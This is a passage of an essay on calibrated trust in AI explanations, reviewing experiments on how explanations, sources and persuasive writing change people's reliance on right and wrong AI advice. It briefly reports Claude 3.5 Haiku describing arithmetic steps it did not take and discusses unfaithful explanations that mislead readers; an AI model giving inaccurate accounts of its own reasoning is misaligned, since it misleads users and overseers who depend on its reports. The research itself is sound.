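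In their model, people act only if their trust is greater than the risk they see in a situation. Two loan officers could therefore trust the bank's system equally and still behave differently if one handles small overdrafts and the other mortgages.

Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from predictability. An employee whose boss always punishes the bearer of bad news can predict the boss's behaviour, but is no more willing to deliver the news. Likewise, a faithful explanation of the bank's system that refuses everyone from a certain postcode makes the system much easier to predict, and gives the people who live there good reason not to trust it.

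This definition was meant for people. Mayer and colleagues say that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to. The philosopher Annette Baier likewise used a separate term for depending on inanimate objects, such as a stool. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, keep the word "trust" for AI because people attribute intentions to AI systems, even though the systems are tools. The choice of word matters little for the loan officer, who can be willing or unwilling to depend on a program that could fail them, whether or not it has intentions.

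Reliance is the observable act of following a system's output. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people use automatic systems, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude that influences reliance without fully determining it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people sometimes also have to rely on a system they don't trust much. A clerk may follow every recommendation only because the bank's rules require it, so how often the clerk agrees with the system would be a poor measure of the clerk's trust.

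Trust and reliance belong to the person, while trustworthiness is the system's actual fitness to be depended on for a given task. The task must be specified because, as Mayer and colleagues point out, the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete unless it says what they are trusted to do. Similarly, Jacovi and colleagues say that people trust an AI system to keep to a particular contract, whether explicit or implied. The bank's system might predict defaults accurately and still break a contract not to discriminate by address.

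### Calibrated and warranted trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See give examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew trusted it and failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators distrusted automatic controllers and rejected them, even though the controllers could have helped.

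A person's trust can be right on average and still be of little use. Suppose the bank's system is correct on 95% of simple applications and 55% of complicated ones, and receives equal numbers of each. A loan officer who expects it to be right 75% of the time has the correct overall figure, but will be too cautious with simple applications and too confident with complicated ones. Lee and See use *resolution* for the ability to distinguish such levels of capability, and *specificity* for whether trust follows the capabilities of particular parts of a system and the system's changes over time. An officer with specific trust might accept the system's arithmetic but double-check the figures it read from a scanned payslip.

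Trust can also match a system's abilities by accident. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a user who trusts an AI model because its interface is well designed. A company with a large budget can often afford both a good interface and a good model, so the user may well be right to expect good predictions. But if the company replaced the model with a worse one and kept the interface, the user would trust it just as much. Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* only if the system's trustworthiness causes it.

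They propose a test based on this definition. Researchers measure people's trust, change how good the system really is, and measure the trust again. The bank could apply this test to its explanations by making its system less accurate in an experiment while keeping the letters equally well written. If readers' trust did not fall, the letters would have the same effect as the attractive interface.

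Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Patients may trust a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses, or one who supports a diagnosis with respectable studies. Jacovi and colleagues call trust based on a record of behaviour extrinsic. Explanations mainly support intrinsic trust, which comes from seeing how the system reaches its decisions. This requires that the user understand the system's *true* reasoning and that the reasoning match the user's own idea of good reasoning. An unfaithful explanation fails the first condition. Even a small, readable set of rules can fail the second if it concerns a specialist subject and the reader does not know what counts as a good reason in that subject.

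### Why trustworthiness comes first

Explanations do not reliably increase trust. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which they had no effect on trust or reduced it, and suggests three reasons. Some people already trust the system completely, and others can't understand the explanation or use it to judge the system. Sometimes the explanation reveals a problem with the system, and then a fall in trust means the explanation has worked.

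A company that only wants more customers might count that fall in trust as a failure. Kästner and colleagues argue that engineers should aim primarily for trustworthiness, for practical, moral and long-term reasons. Designers have much more control over how well a system works than over whether people trust it, since trust also depends on advertising, earlier experiences and friends' opinions. A racist system for assessing defendants is likely to do more harm than a trustworthy one, whether or not the judge trusts it. People persuaded to trust a bad system will probably lose that trust when it fails them, while a good system can earn trust over time.

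The moral argument is strongest where a system will be used whether or not people trust it. If people can refuse to use it, as the paper mill operators did, a trustworthy system may do no good because nobody trusts it. Kästner and colleagues accept that it is ideal to have both trust and trustworthiness, and their claim is only about which should come first.

They also define a system as trustworthy *to a particular person* if it works properly and that person would be justified in believing that it does. A new cancer detector might therefore be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail, but not to the engineer's friend, an oncologist with no insight into it. An accurate explanation could make the detector trustworthy to the oncologist without any change to its code. If trustworthiness means only fitness for the task, the explanation doesn't make the detector more trustworthy,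 but it gives the oncologist better grounds for trusting it. The two definitions differ mostly in wording, and on either one the explanation has to be accurate, because a false account of how the detector works can't justify a belief that it works well.

### How a reason can justify a change in trust

The simplest way an explanation can change trust is by exposing an error in the case at hand. Suppose a clerk typed the applicant's debt level as 65% instead of 15%, and the refusal letter cites the 65%. The applicant can see that the figure is wrong and should lose trust in that decision, but need not trust the program's rules any less, since they correctly handled the number they received. The bank should instead worry about how it enters data.

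A reason can also show what the system tends to base its decisions on. If an analyst establishes that a refusal depended on the applicant's postcode, everyone has grounds to trust the system less with future applications, even if this applicant was a bad risk. A good reason should raise trust in the same way, but one case is a small sample. If postcodes decided 14% of refusals, an auditor who obtained faithful explanations of 20 randomly chosen refusals would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none that were decided by postcode (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the share were only 2%, that chance would be about 67%.

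Knowing a system's reasons can also help a user work out where it will fail. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no task, no better than chance. An explanation reveals that it is more likely to be right about some kinds of case than others. To add some numbers, a loan model might be right about 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, with equal numbers of each. A loan officer who knows this can use the model for salaried applicants and assess the others personally. The model is no more accurate than before, but the officer can now trust it for half of the applications and should trust it much less for the other half.

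Finally, an engineer can use a reason to work out what to repair. This is the only one of these routes that makes the system better suited to its task, and it can benefit applicants who never see an explanation. But the explanation alone does not justify more trust. When the bank discovers that its system uses postcodes, trust should fall, and recover only once there is evidence that the repair has worked. Deleting the postcode from the application might not be enough, because a network could learn to infer it from the branch where the person applied.

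All of these routes except exposing a single error depend on the explanation being faithful. An applicant can spot a wrong debt figure in a letter even if the debt was not the reason for the decision. But if the stated reasons are unfaithful, an auditor who counts them is not sampling the system's actual reasons, and an engineer who relies on them may repair the wrong part.

### Weighing an explanation as evidence

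Often a reader only wants to know whether a particular answer is right. An explanation that looks sound is evidence that the answer is right, but the evidence is weaker if wrong answers often come with explanations that look equally sound.

Suppose a system's answers are right 80% of the time, and the explanations for its right answers look sound to the reader 90% of the time. The table compares two possibilities for the wrong answers, using 1,000 answers in each case.

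| | Explanations of wrong answers look sound 70% of the time | Explanations of wrong answers look sound 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that look sound | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong answers that look sound | 140 | 40 |
| Right answers that look unsound | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong answers that look unsound | 60 | 160 |
| Chance that a sound-looking answer is right | 720 ÷ 860 = 0.84 | 720 ÷ 760 = 0.95 |
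| Chance that an unsound-looking answer is right | 80 ÷ 140 = 0.57 | 80 ÷ 240 = 0.33 |

A sound-looking explanation should raise the reader's trust in the answer from 0.80 to only 0.84 in the middle column, but to 0.95 in the right-hand column. The explanations of right answers are the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the explanations of wrong answers.

The calculation applies Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. Before the reader sees the explanation, the odds that the answer is right are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. The reader multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the rate of sound-looking explanations among right answers divided by the rate among wrong ones. In the middle column the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.29, so the odds become about 5.1 to 1. In the right-hand column it is 0.90 ÷ 0.20 = 4.5, so they become 18 to 1.

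The weaker ratio is plausible. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) found that people who read post-hoc explanations accepted 74% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.28.

To find the ratio, someone has to collect explanations of answers known to be wrong and count how many look sound. A reader can't find it by studying one explanation more carefully, and testing only on right answers would give the same 90% for both columns.

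### What the explanation is worth to a decision

A change in trust matters in practice only if it leads someone to act differently. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes measuring an explanation's value by how much it improves decisions on a specified task.

Suppose that the 1,000 answers are to yes-or-no questions and that every mistake is equally bad. A reader who always follows the system will be right 800 times. If the explanations for wrong answers look sound 20% of the time, the reader can do better by following answers with sound-looking explanations and reversing the others, which gives 720 + 160 = 880 correct decisions. If they look sound 70% of the time, the same policy gives only 720 + 60 = 780, which is worse than ignoring the explanations. In that case, an answer with an unsound-looking explanation still has a 0.57 probability of being right,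 so the best policy is to follow the system every time.

The weaker explanations could still be useful if the reader had another option, such as asking a colleague to review doubtful cases. Whether 0.57 is enough to act on then depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort a review would take, much as people in Mayer and colleagues' model weigh their trust against the risk.

Many explanations are calculated entirely from a system's input and output. Guo and colleagues prove that a perfect reasoner who already had both, and knew exactly how they related to the truth, would gain nothing from such an explanation, because it would contain no new information. The proof also covers summaries of a network's internal activity, provided that the input and output completely determine them.

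Real readers may lack information or overlook what it implies. A loan officer may have the whole application on the screen and still not notice that the debt figure is inconsistent with the bank statements. An explanation that cites the figure can draw attention to it. An applicant may not know which information the bank used. The result shows that this kind of explanation helps by making up for what the reader can't see or work out, so an explanation that is valuable to one reader may be useless to another.

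### Why trust must sometimes fall

*Conservation of Expected Evidence* states that the average of what you might believe after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal what you believe now. So if a bank could be sure that reading explanations would raise people's trust, it should have raised its own estimate of the system before anyone read them.

This rule holds in both columns of the table. When wrong answers look sound 70% of the time, the reader's trust rises by about 4 percentage points in 86% of cases and falls by about 23 points in the other 14%, so the average change is zero. When wrong answers look sound 20% of the time, trust rises by about 15 points in 76% of cases and falls by about 47 points in the other 24%, which also averages to zero. The more informative explanations therefore lower trust more often, and by more. A developer who chose the system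 that reassured more readers would choose the one with the less informative explanations.

The essay uses an account by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of accused witches, to illustrate what happens when people break the rule. Accusers took it as proof of guilt if a woman fled, and also if she stayed, because they said the devil had kept her from leaving. Since they would have drawn the same conclusion from either response, neither was evidence. Someone makes the same mistake if they find a detailed explanation reassuring because it is thorough, and a vague one reassuring because the matter must be too complex to explain.

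The rule applies to the average over all the answers, so trust need not fall for any particular one. It also assumes that the reader starts with a sensible estimate. Someone who wrongly expects a system to be right only 30% of the time may justifiably gain trust from most of the explanations they read.

### How fluency weakens the evidence

Language models can write clearly and confidently about wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose that better writing makes explanations look sound for 98% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. Readers will then find nearly every explanation convincing, but a convincing explanation should raise their trust in an answer only from 0.800 to 0.805. The better writing has made the explanations more persuasive but almost useless as evidence that an answer is right.

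Anyone whose goal is trust itself may be tempted to put simplicity before accuracy. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, suggests that simpler explanations, which people are more likely to understand and accept, may increase trust more than explanations that are more likely to be true. Giving the simpler explanation is sensible if it is also accurate. Otherwise it produces what Jacovi and colleagues call unwarranted trust, because a system with worse reasons could earn just as much.

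Clear writing is still valuable when it makes mistakes easier to find. An explanation should increase trust more when it is harder to make a wrong answer look right to a reader who checks. A proof that survives checking is strong evidence because it is very hard to write a valid proof of a false theorem. It is much easier to find respectable grounds for refusing a loan, since most applicants have some weakness. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people working with AI on quiz questions, accordingly recommends that systems cite evidence explicitly and that people look for signs of real understanding rather than surface familiarity.

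### Checking this answer and predicting the next

Even an unfaithful explanation can justify more trust in an *answer*, because a reader can check the explanation's contents. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it added 36 and 59. It had not done so, but anyone who follows its description can confirm the total. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, suggests that explanations can be similarly useful when people also have the underlying evidence, because the explanations help them judge whether the system has interpreted it correctly.

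Once the reader has checked the sum completely, they no longer need to trust the model about it, because they are no longer vulnerable, in Mayer and colleagues' sense, to its mistakes. The correct answer is some extrinsic evidence of the model's ability at similar sums, but it is no evidence that the model carries the 1.

The bank's letter about debt has the same limits, and checking more letters does not remove them. A regulator who has confirmed the figures in 100 letters knows that the bank had an acceptable justification for each of those refusals, but still has no grounds to expect that the next applicant with no debt will get a loan.

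## What explanations do to people's reliance in experiments

Someone who weighed explanations as evidence would trust a system more after reading some explanations and less after reading others. Experiments show how far real readers adjust their trust in this way.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. They call the result moderate in the abstract, but on the scale they use in the paper, anything from 0.1 to 0.3 is weak. Explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.20² = 0.04). The results also varied between studies much more than chance would explain.

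This correlation can't show whether the trust was calibrated. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and a high rating may or may not be deserved. If explanations raised trust by the same amount in good systems and bad ones, the correlation would still be positive, but people would be no better at telling the two apart. To test this, researchers need to know which of a system's answers are right and count how often people accept the right and the wrong ones.

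Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but only where the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people defer to it would have raised their scores. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants, and tested it on three datasets. People did better with the AI's help than either they or the AI did alone, but explanations didn't improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

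People may be responding partly to the mere presence of a reason. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) describes a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and others in which people agreed to a request more often if it came with a reason. A nonsensical reason worked almost as well as a meaningful one, unless agreeing had more serious consequences.

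### Agreeing with right advice and recovering from wrong advice

If a piece of advice is right, a person gets the answer right by agreeing with it. If the advice is wrong, they have to reject it and find the right answer themselves, which Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, call recovery. In two of their experiments the AI was right 60% of the time, so

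accuracy = 0.6 × agreement with right advice + 0.4 × recovery from wrong advice

Someone who follows all the advice has an agreement rate of 100% and a recovery rate of 0%, and is right 60% of the time.

Their first, smaller experiment used visual puzzles in which the solver has to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a few lines of text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that most affected another network's answer. When students saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, but their confidence hardly changed (from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale). After the explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81, but their accuracy did not improve (48.8%).

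In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 each solved ten hard puzzles. Students without AI got 24.6% right. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap, or the network's probability for each option. They got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and the differences among these four groups were not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance.

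Explanations did much better in the third experiment, which used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The 80 students were divided into four groups of 20. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also read an explanation by ChatGPT-5 got 72.5% right.

The formula shows where these scores came from:

| Task and support | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
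|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 50.5 + 6.5 = 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 45.5 + 15.0 = 60.5% |
| Law questions, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 37.5 + 11.0 = 48.5% |
| Law questions, ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 53.5 + 19.0 = 72.5% |
| Law questions, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 41.0 + 14.5 = 55.5% |
| Law questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 33.0 + 14.0 = 47.0% |

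On the puzzles, students who read explanations agreed with right advice more often than students who saw probabilities, but recovered from wrong advice less than half as often. Those who read explanations would have done slightly better by always following the AI. The difference in recovery is only suggestive. If the kind of support made no difference, gaps at least this large among the four groups would occur 5.5% of the time (p = .055), just above the usual cut-off of 5%. For agreement, they would occur 21% of the time. The groups also solved partly different puzzles, because the researchers chose each group's puzzles to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%.

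On the law questions, ChatGPT-5's explanations made students more likely to agree with right advice and to recover from wrong advice. Accuracy was 24 points higher than with the answer alone, with 16 points coming from more agreement with right advice and 8 from more recovery. The gain was statistically significant, but its exact size is uncertain because each group had 20 people. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying error. Students who saw the explanations still failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

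Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones, but they acknowledge that the experiments differed in other ways, including the AI model. The instructions may matter too. The researchers asked Claude to explain the best choice for the puzzles, but asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every option for the law questions. If students saw all of these comments, they could compare the options even when the AI had picked the wrong one.

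On the puzzles, students would have been more accurate if they had accepted the AI's answer whenever its probability was more than 10 percentage points above the next option's, and otherwise kept their own. When Cohen and colleagues applied this rule afterwards to the group that had seen probabilities, agreement rose to 95.0% and accuracy to 69.5%, but recovery fell to 31.2%. They have not tested the rule on a new group.

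### Arguments for and against an answer

A two-sided explanation argues both for and against the AI's answer to give the reader something to compare. Palod and colleagues tested this on maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited people who had finished high school and could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek's R1, four right and four wrong.

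Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four each saw the answers with one addition: R1's full chain of thought, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation or a two-sided explanation. A different model wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations after R1 had answered.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy |
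|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. For the answer-only group, it is 54.2 ÷ (60.4 + 54.2) = 47.3%.

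In Palod and colleagues' experiment, false trust was highest in the group that saw answers without explanations, and every kind of explanation lowered it. Yet they conclude that only the two-sided explanations really helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and that the other kinds increased false trust. They attribute the high false trust in the group without explanations to the participants' limited knowledge, but they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have known no more.

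The figures support the narrower conclusion that one-sided explanations made people accept more right and more wrong answers, while two-sided explanations made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Even this is uncertain, because each group judged about 100 wrong answers. The difference between 54.2% and 46.9% is therefore about seven judgements, which could easily be chance.

People also did poorly at the task in every group. The likelihood ratio, here based on how often people accepted answers, was only 1.44 for two-sided explanations, 1.39 for chains of thought and 1.11 for answers alone.

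The best kind of explanation may depend on what the reader already knows. When people said they knew how to solve a problem, they judged 80.0% of answers correctly if they saw only the answer and 61.5% if they saw a two-sided explanation. When they thought they might solve it with more time, the figures were 47.4% and 64.0%. These comparisons rest on even fewer judgements.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried giving people arguments against the AI's answer only when they seemed too trusting. Laypeople answered school science questions, doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, and both groups rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after every case. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

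When a participant's trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, which cut the acceptance of wrong advice by 10–23%. When trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons in favour of its answer, which cut the rejection of right advice by 13–31%. Showing either kind of explanation every time helped less and sometimes did harm.

The groups were small, with 20 doctors or 30 laypeople in each. Part of the benefit may come from making people stop and think, because a ten-second pause with no new information reduced over-reliance (following wrong advice) when trust was high. The method also requires a measure of how much a person trusts the system. Srinivasan and Thomason could ask their participants, but their estimates of trust from behaviour alone were not accurate enough to use.

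### Sources, contradictions and persuasive writing

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied links to sources as well as explanations. They showed 308 people a language model's answers to yes-or-no factual questions, and half of the answers were wrong. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly. The first two columns of figures below show how often people agreed with the model, and the last shows their overall accuracy, calculated from those rates.

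| What came with the answer | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, as Bansal and colleagues had found. Sources made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of this protection against wrong answers.

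Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, so any benefit they got from the sources came without reading them. Participants were right 60.1% of the time when they clicked and 49.2% when they did not. This doesn't prove that reading the sources improved their accuracy, because people who check sources may be more careful in general.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. With only three such questions, something else about them could be responsible for the difference.

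Contradictions help readers because they are visible flaws, which better writing could hide. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasive writing does harm. They asked 320 people to predict whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

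Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four versions, although Marusich and colleagues had expected it to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often than the prediction alone did. Extremely persuasive ones had no clear effect on how often people followed it, perhaps because people found them overdone. In an unplanned analysis, much of the extra reliance seemed to be on wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though the timer started only once the whole text had appeared.

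Explanations do not always increase reliance on wrong advice, though. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on claims such as whether a windmill can ever repay the energy used to build it. They could use the verdict or ask for more research. They used right verdicts 73.4% of the time and wrong ones 35.7% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. Seeing an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, or neither made no significant difference.

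These participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen, and 64% of them opened both for every claim. Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading, since 83% of participants without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% of those with one. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much having it improved their judgement. The task also made caution easy, because participants who doubted a verdict could ask for more research without having to find the right answer.

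### Making an answer cheaper to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a single reason why these results vary so much. It argues that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets them check the AI's answer.

In the standard example, an AI states that a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can only trust the AI, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI highlights the route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. The certificates for rejected satellite photographs are similar, because finding one takes a solver much more work than checking it. A valid route confirms the AI's claim, but a route that crosses a wall shows only that the explanation is wrong, because the maze may still have another route.

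Most explanations in the research don't allow such a check. A judge who sees which features most affected a prediction of reoffending learns something about the model, but not whether the defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people check the answers, then looked at whether people and AI together did better than either alone.

| Explanations | Tasks | People and AI together beat both |
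|---|---|---|
| Made the answer checkable | 5 | 5 |
| Did not | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people did as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

This striking pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld sorted the studies after their results had been published, and deciding which tasks count as "checkable" takes some judgement. The five successful tasks, which include trivia questions and mazes, also differ from the others in many ways besides how easy they are to check.

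Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, provide stronger evidence because they varied the effort of checking while keeping the type of task the same. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves and the risk of accepting the AI's answer unchecked. Suppose checking the AI's route through a maze takes 15 seconds. That saves only five seconds if the maze takes 20 seconds to solve, but if it takes five minutes, checking is by far the quickest way to be sure of the answer.

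"Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making" reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance on hard mazes but not on easy ones, and the result for easy mazes matches most earlier studies. Explanations that took less effort to understand reduced over-reliance further. People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money. This last result counts against the idea that over-reliance is simply a fixed bias. It also means that experiments paying a few cents per correct answer may not show how a loan officer or a doctor would behave when a mistake has serious consequences.

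Several other results fit the proposal. Marusich and colleagues found no gain in accuracy when the task was to predict a stranger's income from a paragraph about them, a prediction nobody can check. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources and visible contradictions both reduced over-reliance, and both make an answer easier to check. Palod and colleagues chose people who could not check the answers, and their explanations all produced small gains at best.

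Cohen and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way. Fok and Weld had classed the expert explanations for Bansal and colleagues' logic task as not making the answer checkable. When Cohen and colleagues gave the same explanations to one group, it got 55.5% of the law questions right, less than the AI's 60%. But ChatGPT-5's explanations for the same questions raised accuracy to 72.5%. Checkability must therefore depend on how an explanation is written as well as on the task. Explanations did not improve accuracy on the visual puzzles, although a reader should be able to check an explanation that states a puzzle's rule by testing whether the rule produces the missing panel.

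A supporter of the proposal could reply that turning sentences into shapes takes too much effort for the check to be worthwhile, as Cohen and colleagues suggest. That may be true, but if researchers infer the effort of checking from whether an explanation helped, no result could count against the proposal. They need to measure the effort separately, for example by timing people as they check. The fifth experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues came closer to this by measuring how much money an explanation was worth to people. It was worth more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to understand.

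If the proposal is right, explanations can give only limited help with many of the decisions that regulators care about. A loan officer can check the debt figure that an explanation cites, but can't check whether the applicant will repay the loan until it falls due.

### Whether readers respond to faithfulness

Fok and Weld also conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to decisions about single cases. For example, a highlighted route through a maze is useful if it reaches the exit, however the AI found it. They accept that faithful explanations may help with other tasks, such as debugging a system or predicting how well it will do on new cases.

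Most of the experiments here can't test this, because they measure how well people judge answers and don't vary whether the explanations are faithful. Kim and colleagues define an explanation as supporting details for an answer, whether or not those details reflect how the model reached it.

Papenmeier and colleagues varied how faithful the explanations were. They asked people to label 15 tweets as offensive or not, then label them again with help from a program that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. In each tweet, the program highlighted the four words that had most influenced it for some participants, four random words for others, and nothing for the rest. A sufficiency test confirmed that the influential words were the more faithful explanation. The program produced its original label at least 97% of the time from those words alone, compared with 72–77% from the random ones.

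The analysis covered 286 people in nine groups. These are their average scores on a trust questionnaire:

| Program's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did, and no explanation raised trust. Faithfulness made a clear difference only for the program that was right 76% of the time, where random highlights lowered trust but highlights of the words that influenced the program did not. For the most accurate program, both kinds lowered trust, perhaps because even the faithful highlights did not match what people expected.

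People's behaviour did not match their ratings. When the most accurate program made a mistake, people who had originally labelled the tweet correctly switched to the program's wrong label 36% of the time with faithful highlights, 17% with random ones and 6% with none. If that pattern is real, faithful explanations made people more likely to follow an error. But each person had only about one chance to make such a switch, and the researchers say their measure needs further testing.

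The random highlights were implausible as well as unfaithful, so this experiment can't show how people respond to a convincing explanation that is false. Papenmeier and colleagues leave that question to future research. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Manasi Sharma and others in which, when people saw the two kinds of answer separately, they rated those with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than those with genuine ones.

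Participants in Palod and colleagues' study also had trouble recognising where an explanation came from. When asked whether an explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterwards. They said yes for just 56.5% of the chains of thought, even though these were the only texts R1 wrote before answering.

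A more direct test would give one group of loan officers the bank's false letter about debt and another group an equally well-written letter naming the postcode as the reason. The researchers would then ask both groups whether the refusal was sound and what the system would do with a debt-free applicant from the same postcode.

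## Whether trust requires reasons at all

Some philosophers argue that people can have good grounds to trust a system without knowing anything about its reasons. Medicine has long worked this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation, and they had good evidence all along that it worked.

Alex John London applied this point to AI in a 2019 article on black-box systems in medicine. London argues that doctors' knowledge of causes is often incomplete and precarious, and that when it is, explaining a result matters less than being able to produce it and verify its accuracy. A hospital should therefore judge a diagnostic network as it judges a drug, by how well it did in trials.

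### Trust in a reliable process

In 2021 Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a general version of this view, which they call computational reliabilism. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) describes it as the view that people may believe an AI system's results if the process behind them usually yields trustworthy results. The evidence that it does comes from outside the algorithm. For example, physicians might compare the system's diagnoses with the ones they would have made without it.

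Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent. They write in one place that more transparency is not always necessary, and in another that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for establishing reliability. Ferrario and Loi think the first statement fits the theory better. This seems right, because if test results can establish that a system is reliable, knowing its inner workings can't be necessary.

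In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that people who demand interpretability mistake a means for an end. They want a system to be accurate or free of discrimination, for example, and there are other ways to check whether it is. A regulator could test the bank that turns away everyone from one postcode by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode. If the system refuses one of each pair and approves the other, the regulator has found the problem without reading an explanation.

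This test does recover an operative reason, because it shows that the postcode made a difference. Krishnan's argument therefore works better against the demand for written explanations, or for a view inside the network, than against the demand for reasons as such.

### Proofs that nobody needs to read

A proof can support its conclusion more firmly than any track record, without an account of how the proof was found. In formal verification, someone states precisely what a program must or must not do and writes a proof that it complies, in a language that a computer can check. A small program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step is invalid. Kleppmann (2025) concludes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense while writing such a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

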